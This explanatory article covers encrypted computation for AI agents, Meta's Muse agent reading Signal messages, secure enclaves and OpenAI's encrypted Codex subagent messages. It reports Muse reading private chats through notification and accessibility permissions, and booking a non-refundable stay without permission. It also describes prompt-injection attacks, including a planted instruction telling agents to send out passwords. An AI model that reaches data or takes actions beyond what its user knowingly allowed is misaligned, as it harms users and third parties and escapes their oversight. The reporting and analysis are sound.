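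In the standard version of Level 3 in the revised *AgentCrypt* paper, the agent that answers the question works on plaintext, and the wrapper encrypts only the final result. Homomorphic encryption is an option for data that even this agent must not see. The abstract describes Level 3 as fully encrypted computation using techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which can mislead readers about the standard version.

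The standard version may be adequate for a bank's internal database, because the bank already has the data. Rivals, however, must decide who runs the agent. If one of them does, its staff could read everyone's data through the machine. If an outsider does, the rivals must trust the outsider as they would trust an accountant. The wrapper would still limit what an honest operator's unreliable agent can reveal by mistake. But rivals who want to keep their data from every other party need either the homomorphic option, with a suitable arrangement for the keys, or multiparty computation.

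### The tests and what they cost to run

The researchers tested the system on 914 scenarios. GPT-4o, a language model, generated scenarios and synthetic databases, and people checked them at each stage. Many scenarios involve calculations such as sums, minimums and percentiles on the kinds of data that American and European privacy laws protect. In one, a participant in a clinical trial is allowed to learn the lowest compliance rate in the trial but not who scored lowest on a test. Other scenarios are attacks, including two based on real incidents in which hidden instructions caused an AI system to leak emails or code.

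The paper reports that agents handled 84% of the scenarios correctly and that privacy held in all of them. The average conceals large differences.

| Type of scenario | Number | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for someone else's records | 74 | 98.6% |
| A conditional question like Alice's | 40 | 100% |
| The agent confuses similar names | 48 | 51.2% |
| Data goes to the wrong agent in a chain | 36 | 48.2% |
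| An agent reveals too much while scheduling or negotiating | 34 | 10% |
| Attacks based on real incidents | 12 | 0% |

The total of 914 also seems to count the same 144 scenarios once for each of four types of unintentional error. Those counts average 96%. The other 338 scenarios, which include the attacks and the long conversations, average about 63%. The lower figure is the better guide for rivals' agents, which will have to negotiate and may face deliberate tricks.

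Privacy stays perfect despite so many errors because when an agent sends the wrong record, the recipient can't decrypt it. The paper supports this with a formal argument comparing two situations. In the first, an attacker has complete control over what the language model writes, and only the wrapper protects the data. In the second, the attacker deals with a simulated agent that can fetch only the entries the attacker may see. If no attacker can tell the two situations apart, the real system reveals nothing beyond those entries. This is stronger evidence than a test score because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. It assumes that the wrapper works as intended and that the attacker can't modify it.

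"Privacy" here means that nobody decrypted data without the right key, which is narrower than the everyday sense. In one experiment, the researchers added a compliance agent and told it to reject questions about who ranked highest or lowest on some measure, but it let them through. The paper still counts privacy as perfect in that experiment because the encryption enforced the policies on the data. An organisation that relied on instructions to the compliance agent, without turning them into policies, would have had less protection than it thought.

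Two other experiments come closer to separate organisations. In one, two agents each held half of the databases, and the system chose the wrong database about 8% of the time. In the other, each agent held half of the rows of every database, as two hospitals might, and the error rate was about 6%. The data again stayed private throughout. But the same researchers set up both agents, and neither agent had a reason to deceive the other or learn its secrets.

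The paper measures the speed of homomorphic encryption on a rented cloud machine with four virtual processors. Sorting 50 encrypted numbers took around 150 seconds, while an ordinary computer sorts 50 unencrypted numbers in far less than a thousandth of a second. A second type of homomorphic encryption took about ten times as long as the first on lists of 64.

Sorting is slow because it depends on comparisons. The researchers configured the scheme for 30 successive multiplications when comparing numbers, against one when adding them, and each extra layer adds computation. A two-minute wait would matter little to hospitals that need one answer a month, but it would be too long for an agent that compares thousands of offers while a customer waits. The standard Level 3 avoids this delay, but only by letting the answering agent see the data.

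### Tags and the master secret

*AgentCrypt* is designed to protect tagged data, so someone has to attach the correct policy to every sensitive item before the agents start. If a tag is missing, the system stops and returns an error that reveals nothing about the data. This is a sensible way to fail, but it might cause frequent errors at a company with disorganised records.

A wrong tag is harder to catch. If someone tags a salary as visible to all staff, the wrapper will show it to all of them, because it relies on the tag to decide who has access. This risk grows when data isn't in neat tables. A contract may mention a price in one clause and a condition that reveals the price in another. *AgentCrypt* suggests using language models to tag data that has no existing policies. That is probably the only practical way to tag millions of documents, but it reintroduces the kind of model error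 that the wrapper was meant to make harmless. People could at least check the tags before the agents receive any data.

Even with perfect tags, the framework leaves the column names and the column of identifiers unencrypted. If a clinic uses patients' names as identifiers, anyone who sees that column can tell who its patients are. Using random codes instead would avoid this.

With identity-based encryption, whoever holds the key centre's master secret can issue a private key for any policy and decrypt everything encrypted under it. Inside one company, this resembles the access the company already has, but between rivals it amounts to key escrow, and neither would want the other to run the centre. They could split the master secret so that the centre can issue keys only when both agree.

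### A price that reveals the secret

Even flawless encryption can't hide what the answer itself gives away. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 120 for some goods and a seller will accept at least 100. Neither wants to reveal its limit, so their agents run an encrypted calculation. It checks whether the buyer's limit $b$ is at least as high as the seller's limit $s$. If so, it announces a deal at the midpoint:

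$$p = \frac{b + s}{2} = \frac{120 + 100}{2} = 110.$$

Neither agent has seen the other's number. But the seller knows the rule, the price and its own limit, so it can work backwards:

$$b = 2p - s = 2 \times 110 - 100 = 120.$$

The buyer can do the same and learn that the seller would have accepted 100. Both secrets are then revealed, even though the encryption worked as promised. *AgentCrypt* acknowledges the general point that a decrypted result necessarily reveals the function's output, and notes that this is the standard limit of secure computation.

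In a single sale, the damage may be small, since the price is already fixed when the seller works out the buyer's limit. The damage is greater if they negotiate again the next year, because the seller then starts out knowing that the buyer was willing to pay 120. A seller with a thousand customers would learn a thousand limits this way without decrypting any of them, while each customer would learn only that seller's limit.

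The agents could reveal less by announcing only whether a deal is possible. The seller would then learn only that the buyer's limit is at least 100. But this protection weakens if the seller's agent can repeat the test with other numbers. If the buyer's limit is a whole number from 1 to 128, seven well-chosen comparisons are enough to find it. Such tests take agents little effort, so the buyer's agent would have to limit how many it answers.

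They could also draw the price at random between the two limits. If the draw gave 107, the seller would learn only that the buyer would pay at least 107. On average, each side would do as well as at the midpoint, though either might do worse in a particular sale. For statistics about many people, *AgentCrypt* recommends a related technique, differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result that no single person's data changes it much. The paper describes using differential privacy in AI chats as an unsolved problem, and mentions an attack on one such system that succeeded nearly half the time.

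Encryption also doesn't make anyone tell the truth. With the midpoint rule, each side has a reason to lie:

| Buyer reports | Seller reports | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (true) | 100 (true) | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 104 | 100 (true) | 102 | 18 | 2 |
| 120 (true) | 116 | 118 | 2 | 18 |
| 108 | 112 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who reports a limit of 104 pays 102 and gains 8 more than by reporting the true limit. The lie also hides that limit, since the seller will calculate it as 104. But if both sides misreport their limits, they may miss a deal worth 20 to them together.

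A fixed price removes the reason to lie. If both sides agree in advance to trade at 110 whenever both can accept it, a false report can't change the price, and can only lead a side to miss a good deal or accept a bad one. The drawback is that a buyer with a limit of 108 and a seller with a limit of 100 will no longer trade, though both could gain. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this kind of problem is general. When each side's limit is private and either limit could be the higher, no rule can secure every worthwhile deal without giving a side reason to lie, taking away a side's freedom to refuse, or needing an outside subsidy. Encryption doesn't change this, because it hides what a side reports without removing the incentive to report falsely.

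No outside document can prove the most that a buyer is willing to pay, but some other inputs are easier to verify. If a bank signs a statement of the buyer's balance, the buyer's agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the balance exceeds 120 without revealing the balance itself.

### Who gains most

When organisations pool data, the smaller one often has more to gain. Suppose a clinic with 50 patients and a hospital with 5,000 similar patients want to estimate the average effect of a drug. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so pooling makes the clinic's error about ten times smaller ($\sqrt{5050/50} \approx 10$) but reduces the hospital's by only about 0.5%.

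The smaller side may also reveal more. If the agents announce the average over all 5,050 patients, $\bar{x}$, the hospital can remove its own average, $\bar{x}_h$, and calculate the clinic's:

$$\bar{x}_c = \frac{5050\,\bar{x} - 5000\,\bar{x}_h}{50}.$$

The clinic can do the reverse. But an average over 50 people reveals much more about each of them than an average over 5,000, especially if the hospital already knows some of them. The patients also have a stake, and their consent is separate from the clinic's.

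The hospital also loses almost nothing by walking away, so it can ask for payment or insist on the questions that suit it. A more skilful negotiating agent could widen this advantage. The hospital may therefore take most of the financial gain, even if the clinic gains more in accuracy. The clinic should still end up no worse off than without the exchange if it is really free to refuse and understands what the average reveals.

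These proposals offer little evidence of how this works out in practice. ARIA expects small research teams and clinics to benefit because cheap agents would give them tools that only large companies can now afford. That is plausible, and free open-source tools would help, but the agency offers examples rather than data. The adopters it names for the underlying cryptography, TikTok and Google, are both large companies. *AgentCrypt* measures whether agents complete their tasks and whether data leaks, but not what either side gains.

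A fair trial would pair organisations of very different sizes and give some pairs encrypted computation and others a trusted intermediary. It would record what each side earned, what it learned about the other, and whether its reports were true. If the small organisations did better with encryption than with the intermediary, this would be good evidence for ARIA's hope. Encryption would pass much more easily if the trial compared it only with no cooperation, but the result would not show whether the small organisations needed encryption or whether a trusted intermediary would have been enough.

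## People and agents in encrypted conversations: Signal, WhatsApp and Muse

The organisations in those exchanges know that agents are handling their data, and each can refuse to take part, but people in a private chat may have no idea that an agent is reading it. End-to-end encryption stops the messaging service and everyone else between the endpoints from reading the messages. However, an AI agent on one person's phone may be able to read whatever the phone can display.

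### How Muse read Signal messages

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States in September 2026. Muse sends emails, books travel and makes purchases. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it keeps working after its user closes the app. Signal, a messaging app from a nonprofit foundation, encrypts conversations end to end and competes with WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters investigation from that November, for which reporters read more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse, on her personal phone, had surprised her by reminding her to answer her sister's Signal message. She said she had definitely not given it access to other apps and did not recall being asked. A colleague replied that Muse had default permission on Android phones to read push notifications,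 the alerts that appear when a message arrives.

Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. Muse has a "Connector" tool for linking other apps, but on an Android phone and an Apple laptop it bypassed it and used permissions from its initial setup. It took the text from notifications on the phone, and on the laptop it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple provides for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

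Muse read Signal messages on both devices without breaking Signal's encryption. As Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, each device had already decrypted the messages for its owner.

The tests are good evidence that Muse could access the messages, but weaker evidence that it does so unasked, because the testers told it to. The claim that it does so unasked rests on the employee's post. Reuters could not say how many people were affected, but the number could be large, since people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times.

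Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the reported problems "isolated incidents" and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. In other complaints, Muse sent employees what looked like strangers' messages. Roberts attributed many of these complaints to hallucination, meaning that the model made things up. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances in some of those messages were real. But hallucination can't explain the Signal tests, because Muse retrieved actual text in them. Meta also said that employees and the public use different versions of Muse, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*. This makes the employee's post a less reliable guide to the public version, but it does little to explain the results of tests that outsiders carried out.

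Roberts and the employee could both be right about permissions. Someone who taps "allow" on a request to read notifications has explicitly granted permission. But they may have wanted help with reminders, without realising that the permission also covers the text of any message an app displays in an alert.

### What Signal and Apple changed

Two days after the investigation appeared, Signal announced new restrictions. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026), the foundation's president, writes that the restrictions target the agents now built into phones, such as Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence, which can read what is on the screen. On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots of its chats by default. On Android, it does so when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the protection off, and TechRadar's *Signal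 can now block AI agents out of your private chats* reports that iPhone users can also pause it for ten minutes.

These restrictions don't cover either of the routes that Muse used in the tests.

| Device | How Muse got the text | Does Signal's block stop this? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Notifications | No | Withdrawing Muse's notification permission, or hiding message text in alerts |
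| Mac | Screenshots and accessibility tools | No, because Signal can't reliably block screenshots on a Mac | Apple's new permissions |
| iPhone | It didn't, because the phone blocked it | The block is aimed at Siri AI | Excluding Signal from Siri AI in the phone's settings |

Apple introduced the setting in the last row with iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026) welcomed it in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had campaigned for it. The EFF also praised Signal for turning its own block on by default (Klosowski, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, 2026). The default matters because people who don't know that an agent can read their chats won't look for a setting to stop it.

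Apple announced that a test version of macOS 27.3 splits one broad permission into two, so an app that needs accessibility tools doesn't automatically get the power to override other apps' protections. Users can limit an agent to certain apps or folders, or make it ask every time, and an indicator appears when one app controls another. Reuters reported that the update effectively closed the route its testers had found. But Shivam notes that permissions granted before the update stay in effect, so people who had already set up Muse may remain exposed until they review their settings.

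The restrictions also inconvenience Signal's users. Someone who wants to screenshot a threat as evidence has to turn the protection off first. Whittaker acknowledges that apps can't keep agents out without "drastic compromises to the core user experience", because operating system makers offer no simple way to block them.

### Whittaker's warning

Whittaker had made the general argument ten months earlier, in a Davos interview that Bloomberg (2026) reported in January. She called the deeper integration of agents into devices "pretty perilous" for encrypted services. To organise a birthday party, an agent needs access to contacts, messages, a calendar and perhaps a credit card. An operating system normally keeps each app's data separate, but an agent collects it all in its context window, the text its model is working with. She called this "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between the app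 and the operating system. An attacker who hijacks the agent can get all the data at once without attacking Signal.

The Muse tests support her claim that an agent can get around an app's encryption. They involved no attacker, so they don't bear on her claim about hijacking. She also spoke of agents with "root" permissions, meaning complete control of a device, but Muse got around the encryption with much less access. The problem is therefore harder to contain than she suggested, because denying an agent full control isn't enough to protect the messages.

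Whittaker has an interest in the matter as head of a WhatsApp competitor, and Signal's staff helped with the tests. Still, Apple and Google did not dispute the findings when Reuters presented them, and both said they were considering changes.

The iPhone results also complicate her argument. They suggest that the maker of an operating system can keep an outside agent away from other apps if it chooses. But Apple also builds its own agent, Siri AI, into the iPhone's operating system and decides what it may read. A rule that blocks Muse but allows Siri AI protects users from Meta and also protects Apple from a competing assistant. Signal has no such power over either agent. Whittaker therefore asks for a standard way for any app to declare itself off-limits to AI, including the operating system's own agent. It would cover screen reading, files and notifications.

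### Where the "end" is

Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, asked whether AI features are compatible with encrypted messaging. They define an endpoint as a user and the devices on which they have set up the app, and they call processing "endpoint-local" only if it happens entirely on the user's physical device. They explicitly exclude a private container in the cloud, even one reserved for a single user. Muse came out later, but its cloud computers fit that description, so a Signal message that reaches one has left the endpoint.

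They define a third party as anyone who is neither the sender nor an intended recipient of a particular message. If Alice asks a company's chatbot about the weather, the company is the intended recipient, so it isn't a third party. If Bob writes to Alice and her assistant passes his message to the same company, the company is a third party because Bob meant the message for Alice.

Confidentiality in their sense means that a third party must not learn anything about a message's content, not even its first letter. So an assistant that uploads only a summary of Bob's message still violates it.

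Encryption could never have stopped Alice from showing Bob's message to a friend. Knodel and colleagues accept this objection, but they point out that showing someone a letter takes a deliberate act. A phone can send copies of every message automatically, and most users would never notice. In the Reuters investigation, for example, even the person who received the sister's message didn't know that Muse could see it.

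The definition is also stricter than what people usually mean by an encrypted app. By the paper's own account, no major messenger meets it completely. Signal and WhatsApp both have optional features, such as link previews, that reveal a little to third parties. The paper allows these if the amount revealed is strictly limited and users can turn them off, though it describes "strictly limited" as vague. It does not make the same exception for AI assistants, because an assistant that summarises chats may process most of what people write.

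### Why secure enclaves offer less

The safest place to run an AI model is on the phone, but phones can't run the largest models. Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a server run them on messages it can't read, but it is prohibitively expensive. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, a company that works on the technology, of about $5,000 for each word an average-sized language model produces.

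Companies use secure enclaves instead. The process has four steps:

1. The enclave's hardware produces evidence of which program it has loaded. This is called remote attestation.
2. The phone checks the evidence, then encrypts the message $x$ so that only the enclave can decrypt it.
3. The enclave decrypts the message, runs the program $\Pi$, and encrypts the answer $\Pi(x)$.
4. The phone receives the answer and decrypts it.

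If everything works, the company that owns the server sees only ciphertext. But the message is in plaintext inside the enclave, where the chip's design protects it. The common encryption schemes have withstood decades of attempts to break them. Enclaves are newer, and researchers keep finding flaws in ones already in use. Attackers can sometimes work out secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as how it uses memory shared with other programs, and nobody knows how to prevent all such attacks. Users must also trust everyone who designed, made and installed the chip, and attestation usually relies on a trusted authority, such as the chip's maker.

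The paper calls the two kinds of protection "incomparable" in a technical sense, because they depend on different assumptions. In a chat, though, the enclave is used in addition to the encryption, so the message stays private only if the encryption, both people's phones and the enclave are all secure. An encrypted chat with an enclave is in that sense weaker than the same chat without one, because the enclave can only add ways for privacy to fail.

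| Where the model reads the message | Can the agent's vendor read it? | Compatible with end-to-end encryption, according to Knodel and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's phone | No, if the data stays there | Yes |
| On a server, in plaintext | Yes | No |
| On a server, in an enclave | Not unless the enclave fails | Not in the strict sense |
| On a server, under homomorphic encryption | No | In principle, but not yet practical |

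Phones have security flaws too, and end-to-end encryption has always depended on phones. But an attacker who breaks into one phone gets one person's messages, while a flaw in a company's enclaves could expose many people who have never heard of enclaves. In *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, Knodel and Fábrega (2025) object to using enclaves in services that promise end-to-end encryption, but still describe them as a substantial improvement over processing in plaintext and suitable for some other purposes.

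### What Apple and Meta offer

The companies' best argument is that people want these features and will get them elsewhere if their messaging app doesn't offer them. Someone who comes back to 200 unread messages may paste them into an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can then read and store them. Processing the messages in an enclave is safer than that for everyone in the chat.

Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute. According to the documentation that Knodel and colleagues reviewed in early 2025, a fairly small model on the phone handled simple requests, and the phone sent harder ones to enclaves in Apple's data centres. The enclaves deleted the user's data after answering. Apple published each version of the enclaves' software in a tamper-proof log so that outside experts could look for problems, and it X-rayed hardware during assembly to detect tampering. It had not explained how the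 phone decided which requests to send, or whether users would be told.

WhatsApp has a similar system, Private Processing, which uses enclaves on Meta's servers for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta intends it to let people use AI on their chats without Meta or WhatsApp being able to read them. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Meta introduced private processing in WhatsApp first and later extended it to its other apps. Private Processing differs from the Meta AI chatbot in WhatsApp, which people call into a group by typing its name. In early 2025 the chatbot could read only messages that mentioned it and direct replies to those messages. Meta could train its models on all of these, and users could not opt out.

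Muse currently offers less protection than Private Processing. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each user gets a separate virtual machine, an emulated computer in the cloud that other people's agents can't reach. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and users get a full record of what it has done. Meta also says it doesn't share users' conversations with its advertising systems. But it trains its models on those conversations unless users opt out. AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* reports that only company policy, not cryptography, prevents Meta's employees from accessing the data.

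Meta has promised a stronger mode, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only users hold. According to AI Central, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, is designing it. Meta plans to publish the design and have independent experts audit it. In September it said the mode would arrive later in 2026, but news reports up to late November do not mention a launch.

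Muse works while its user is asleep, so the virtual machine has to decrypt the user's data without the user's phone. Even if only the user holds the key, the data's protection therefore depends partly on the hardware in Meta's data centre, which has the weaknesses described above. The published description doesn't make clear whether the AI model would run inside the protected machine. If it ran elsewhere, text would have to leave the machine each time the model processed it.

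If Meta's confidential mode works as intended, the company will no longer be able to read its users' data, and will lose one way of finding out what Muse does wrong. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta would depend on users to notice and report such mistakes. Users have a strong reason to check the record of Muse's actions, because Meta's terms hold them responsible for those actions.

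Whittaker's objection to these systems would apply even if the hardware were perfect. She argues that confidential computing lets the provider decide how much privacy people get, if any. The user of an enclave can check what program is running today, but the company decides what the next version will do and whether to keep offering the service. Meta's business model gives some reason for hope. Fried quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta expects to profit over time from a small fee on transactions. Such a fee doesn't require reading chats to target advertisements, though it does give Meta an interest in what Muse buys.

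### People who never agreed to the agent

All these protections are between a user and a company. The sister who wrote on Signal isn't Muse's user, so she has no account settings to change, and nobody asked for her permission. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that blocking screenshots on one phone does nothing if the other person has turned the protection off.

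The problem gets worse in groups. Suppose each of the other $n$ members has an agent that can read the chat with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The probability that at least one agent can read it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If only 5% of people have such an agent, a message to 20 others has about a 64% chance of reaching at least one agent. To prevent this, the sender would have to persuade every member of the group to change their settings, and couldn't check that they did.

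An agent that reads a chat can also shift bargaining power between the people in it. Suppose a tenant tells her landlord on Signal that she has lost her job and may pay late. Months later, the landlord might have forgotten, but the landlord's agent still has the message and brings it up when drafting an offer for the new lease. An enclave would hide the message from the vendor, but the agent would still use it on the landlord's behalf. An agent that runs entirely on the landlord's phone would do the same, even though Knodel and colleagues would count that setup as compatible with end-to-end encryption.

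They do address consent, recommending that AI features in encrypted apps generally be off until people opt in, and that apps not promise end-to-end encryption without qualification if third parties process messages by default. They add that meaningful consent depends on exactly what people agree to, how easily they can refuse, whether the whole group agrees, and how the choice can change over time.

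Group consent is hard to put into practice. If everyone must agree, one person can stop nineteen others from using a summary tool. If a majority is enough, anyone who objects must accept the agent or leave the group. New members may object to an agent that the group approved before they joined. If someone withdraws consent, deleting their old messages won't help unless the agent also deletes what it stored from those messages.

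Agents could avoid much of this by working like the chatbot in WhatsApp, which can read only the messages addressed to it. Such an agent needs no permission for the other messages, and everyone in the conversation can see when somebody uses it. Members can still copy other people's messages into a question, but they have to do so deliberately, as they would when showing a letter to a friend. This doesn't justify Meta's use of the questions for training. Knodel and colleagues would allow that only for models available solely to the people in the conversation. Shared models sometimes reproduce their training data in answers to strangers.

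Regulators have begun to consider people whose contacts use AI agents. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that Ireland's data protection authority got the social network X to stop training AI on third parties' data that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who had connected the agent. This restricts training, but the agent can still read the photos.

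### Agents in workplace teams

The employee who heard from Muse about her sister worked for the company that made it, so software her employer operated had access to a private message from a relative. Most employers don't make their own agents, but many choose which agents their staff work with, and that creates a similar problem.

Someone who dislikes an agent in a group of friends can leave the group, but an employee who leaves a team's chat may lose the job, so clicking "I agree" is weak evidence that the employee wants the agent there. If the employer runs the agent and can search its memory, it can learn who complains about the manager or asks colleagues about their pay. End-to-end encryption would keep the messaging company from reading the chat, but not the employer. It could even make employees less careful, because the app still displays a promise of privacy.

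Employers have legitimate claims too, because they need to know what an agent promised a customer, and some are legally required to keep records. An engineer who lets a personal agent read the team's chat may also send the company's plans to that agent's vendor without the employer's agreement. If only the vendor can decrypt the messages, as with those OpenAI encrypts between its agents, both employer and employee depend on the vendor to find out what the agents wrote.

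A fairer arrangement would make the agent a visible member of the team's chat, able to read only what people address to it. The employer would supply the agent and keep a record of its work that employees could also read. The agent would have no access to personal phones or private chats, and employees could refuse to connect them and would not have to give a reason. Such an agent would be less useful because it could not tell someone returning from holiday what the team had discussed, since it would not have received most of the messages.

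## OpenAI's encrypted messages between agents, whose key the vendor holds

In June 2026, customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost part of their ability to read the messages between their agents. An employer needs to read these messages if it wants a record of what its agents did. Codex edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, while the language models that direct it run on OpenAI's servers. For a large job, a main agent divides the work among subagents, so one might change code while another writes tests for it. Codex used to save the main agent's instructions to the subagents on the developer's computer in plaintext. After the change, it saved them as ciphertext that only OpenAI could decrypt.

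### The path of one instruction

*Codex Is Still Open Source*, a blog analysis of the change, uses the example of a main agent that asks a subagent to review some changes to a login system. After the change, such an instruction takes this route:

1. The main agent's model writes the instruction on OpenAI's servers.
2. OpenAI's Responses API, the service through which other software uses its models, encrypts the instruction and sends the ciphertext to Codex on the developer's computer.
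3. Codex saves the ciphertext in its log. It has no key, so it can't decrypt it.
4. To start the subagent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to the Responses API.
5. OpenAI's servers decrypt it and pass the plaintext to the subagent's model.
6. The subagent does the review. Codex runs its commands on the developer's computer and logs them in plaintext.

OpenAI merged the change into Codex's open-source code on 5 June and released it three days later, according to Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex. The encryption covers the instruction that starts a subagent, later messages to it, and follow-up tasks. It applies only to the newer of Codex's two systems for coordinating agents, and the older one still uses plaintext.

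Developers couldn't always choose between encryption and plaintext. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI for a while forced encryption on GPT-5.5 even when developers had switched it off, then apparently moved that model back to plaintext. At the time of the report, OpenAI still forced encryption on Sol and Terra, the larger GPT-5.6 models, while Luna, the smallest, used plaintext.

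OpenAI also offers subagents to customers who build their own applications on the Responses API. The feature was still in beta in November 2026. Its documentation describes an "agent_message" item that carries an encrypted message from one agent to another. The feature covers the whole GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, so here even Luna's messages arrive encrypted. The documentation's example is a message from a subagent back to the main agent, so the encryption isn't limited to instructions.

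### What the customer can still read

The table shows what a customer of the API feature can read.

| Part of the record | Readable? |
|---|---|
| The user's request to the main agent | Yes |
| Each agent's name and position in the team | Yes |
| Which agent wrote to which | Yes |
| How much of the earlier conversation a new subagent receives | Yes |
| The instruction to a subagent | No |
| Other messages between agents | No |
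| Subagents' calls to the customer's own tools, and the results | Yes |
| Subagents' text output | Yes |
| The main agent's final answer | Yes |
| The models' reasoning | No, and OpenAI provides no summary of it |

This leaves the customer with a lot of information. For example, an agent named "/root/reviewer/tester" is presumably testing something for a reviewer. OpenAI also publishes the standard instructions it gives every agent on working in a team, but the customer can't read what the agents write to each other.

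Encrypting instructions between agents hides more from customers than encrypting models' reasoning, which OpenAI has long done. A single agent could make the same plan in its reasoning without writing to anyone, but a customer can normally ask OpenAI for a summary of that reasoning. With subagents, the customer gets neither the summary nor the instruction. *Codex Is Still Open Source* draws a different distinction, that reasoning stays within one model while an instruction causes another agent to act. This is a little too simple, because a single agent also acts on its reasoning.

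### The complaint

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, reported the problem on 13 June as issue 28058 on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. The report's title uses the word "regression" (Remizov, 2026), which programmers use for an update that breaks something that used to work. In his view, the update had broken the readable record of tasks.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to remove some outdated tests, and a subagent deletes the whole test folder. The log shows the request and the delete command, but not the instruction the main agent gave the subagent. The main agent may have told the subagent to delete the folder, or the subagent may have misread a correct instruction. The developer might forbid the main agent to delegate deletions in the first case, or give subagents fewer permissions in the second. Without the instruction, the developer has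 to guess which happened or try to reproduce the mistake. Subagents can also start their own subagents, with no fixed limit on depth, and each level adds another instruction the developer can't read.

A readable instruction can also help prevent harm. Suppose an attacker hides text in a code file telling AI agents to send passwords to an outside address, and the main agent passes this instruction to a subagent. Security software that scans instructions could stop the subagent before it acts. If the instruction is encrypted, the software can't read it, so the company has to catch the subagent's command instead. It may well do so, because Codex can still block unfamiliar web addresses and ask for approval before risky actions, but the company has lost one layer of defence.

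Vaughan quotes the consulting firm McKinsey's advice that companies record agents' prompts as well as their actions. A subagent's prompt includes the main agent's instruction, so a company that uses Codex with encrypted messages between agents can't fully follow this advice. Some companies are also legally required to keep such records.

According to The Decoder, several developers have also found that subagents couldn't start work because the system failed to decrypt their instructions, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions* reports that some developers have stopped using subagents or moved to open-source tools. These are individual complaints, and nobody has published figures on how common the failures or these responses are.

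### A readable copy beside the encrypted one

Remizov proposed keeping the encrypted instruction and adding a readable copy for the customer. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI would still deliver the ciphertext to the subagent's model, but a separate field would hold the task in plaintext, and Codex would save it in the session's history. The same would apply to follow-up tasks and other messages, as well as new tasks. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version that lets the customer choose encryption alone, encryption with an audit copy, or plaintext.

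This is close to the audit copy in the flight example, except that the vendor would keep the delivery key. A volunteer's modified version of Codex already does something similar, so the idea is at least feasible.

The harder problem is making sure the copy matches the original. Codex can't make the copy itself because it never has the plaintext. Either OpenAI's servers have to copy the instruction before encrypting it, or the main agent's model has to write the task twice. A model that writes it twice may leave something out of the readable version, by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it, and the customer would then have a readable but misleading record. OpenAI's servers can avoid this by making the copy automatically, so the proposal works best if OpenAI adopts it.

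According to Vaughan, OpenAI hadn't officially replied by 27 July, but two days earlier he had quoted an OpenAI contributor who declined the change and said that "the protocol remains under development". The documentation from November still describes encrypted messages and lists no setting for a readable copy. It covers the API feature, so it doesn't rule out a separate change to Codex's own logs. Apart from GPT-5.5's return to plaintext, there is no sign that OpenAI has changed its approach.

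### Why OpenAI might want this

The code change came without a reason, and The Decoder found that OpenAI had not given one since. All the explanations are therefore conjecture.

Many developers suspect that OpenAI encrypts the instructions to stop rivals from training their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. This would explain why customers can't read the instructions, since a rival can sign up as a customer. It would also explain why OpenAI at first required encryption for the larger models but not for the smallest, from which a rival would learn less. But rivals can still train on the subagents' output and the final answers, so the encryption would protect only the models' skill at dividing up work and explaining it to other agents. That skill may be valuable, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown how valuable.

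Privacy may also explain the encryption, and The Decoder finds this just as plausible. An OpenAI engineer explained in January 2026 that Codex sends the earlier conversation back to OpenAI with each new request. According to PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI*, OpenAI chose this over a simpler design because business customers don't want it to store their code. If OpenAI doesn't store the instruction either, the customer's computer has to keep it until the subagent needs it.

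This explains why the instruction passes through the customer's computer, but not why the customer can't read it there. The user's requests and the results of commands pass through the same computer in plaintext. Encryption does stop a thief who copies the log from reading the instruction, but the thief could still read the code and the commands.

Or OpenAI may want to prevent malicious software on the developer's computer from changing an instruction on its way to the subagent. A digital signature would do this without hiding the instruction. The simplest explanation may be convenience. OpenAI already had a system that encrypts reasoning and sends it through the customer's computer, and its engineers may have reused it for agents' messages without thinking much about who would want to read them.

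Of these aims, only protection against copying requires hiding the messages from customers, so it is the best explanation if OpenAI hid them deliberately. The case for convenience is also good.

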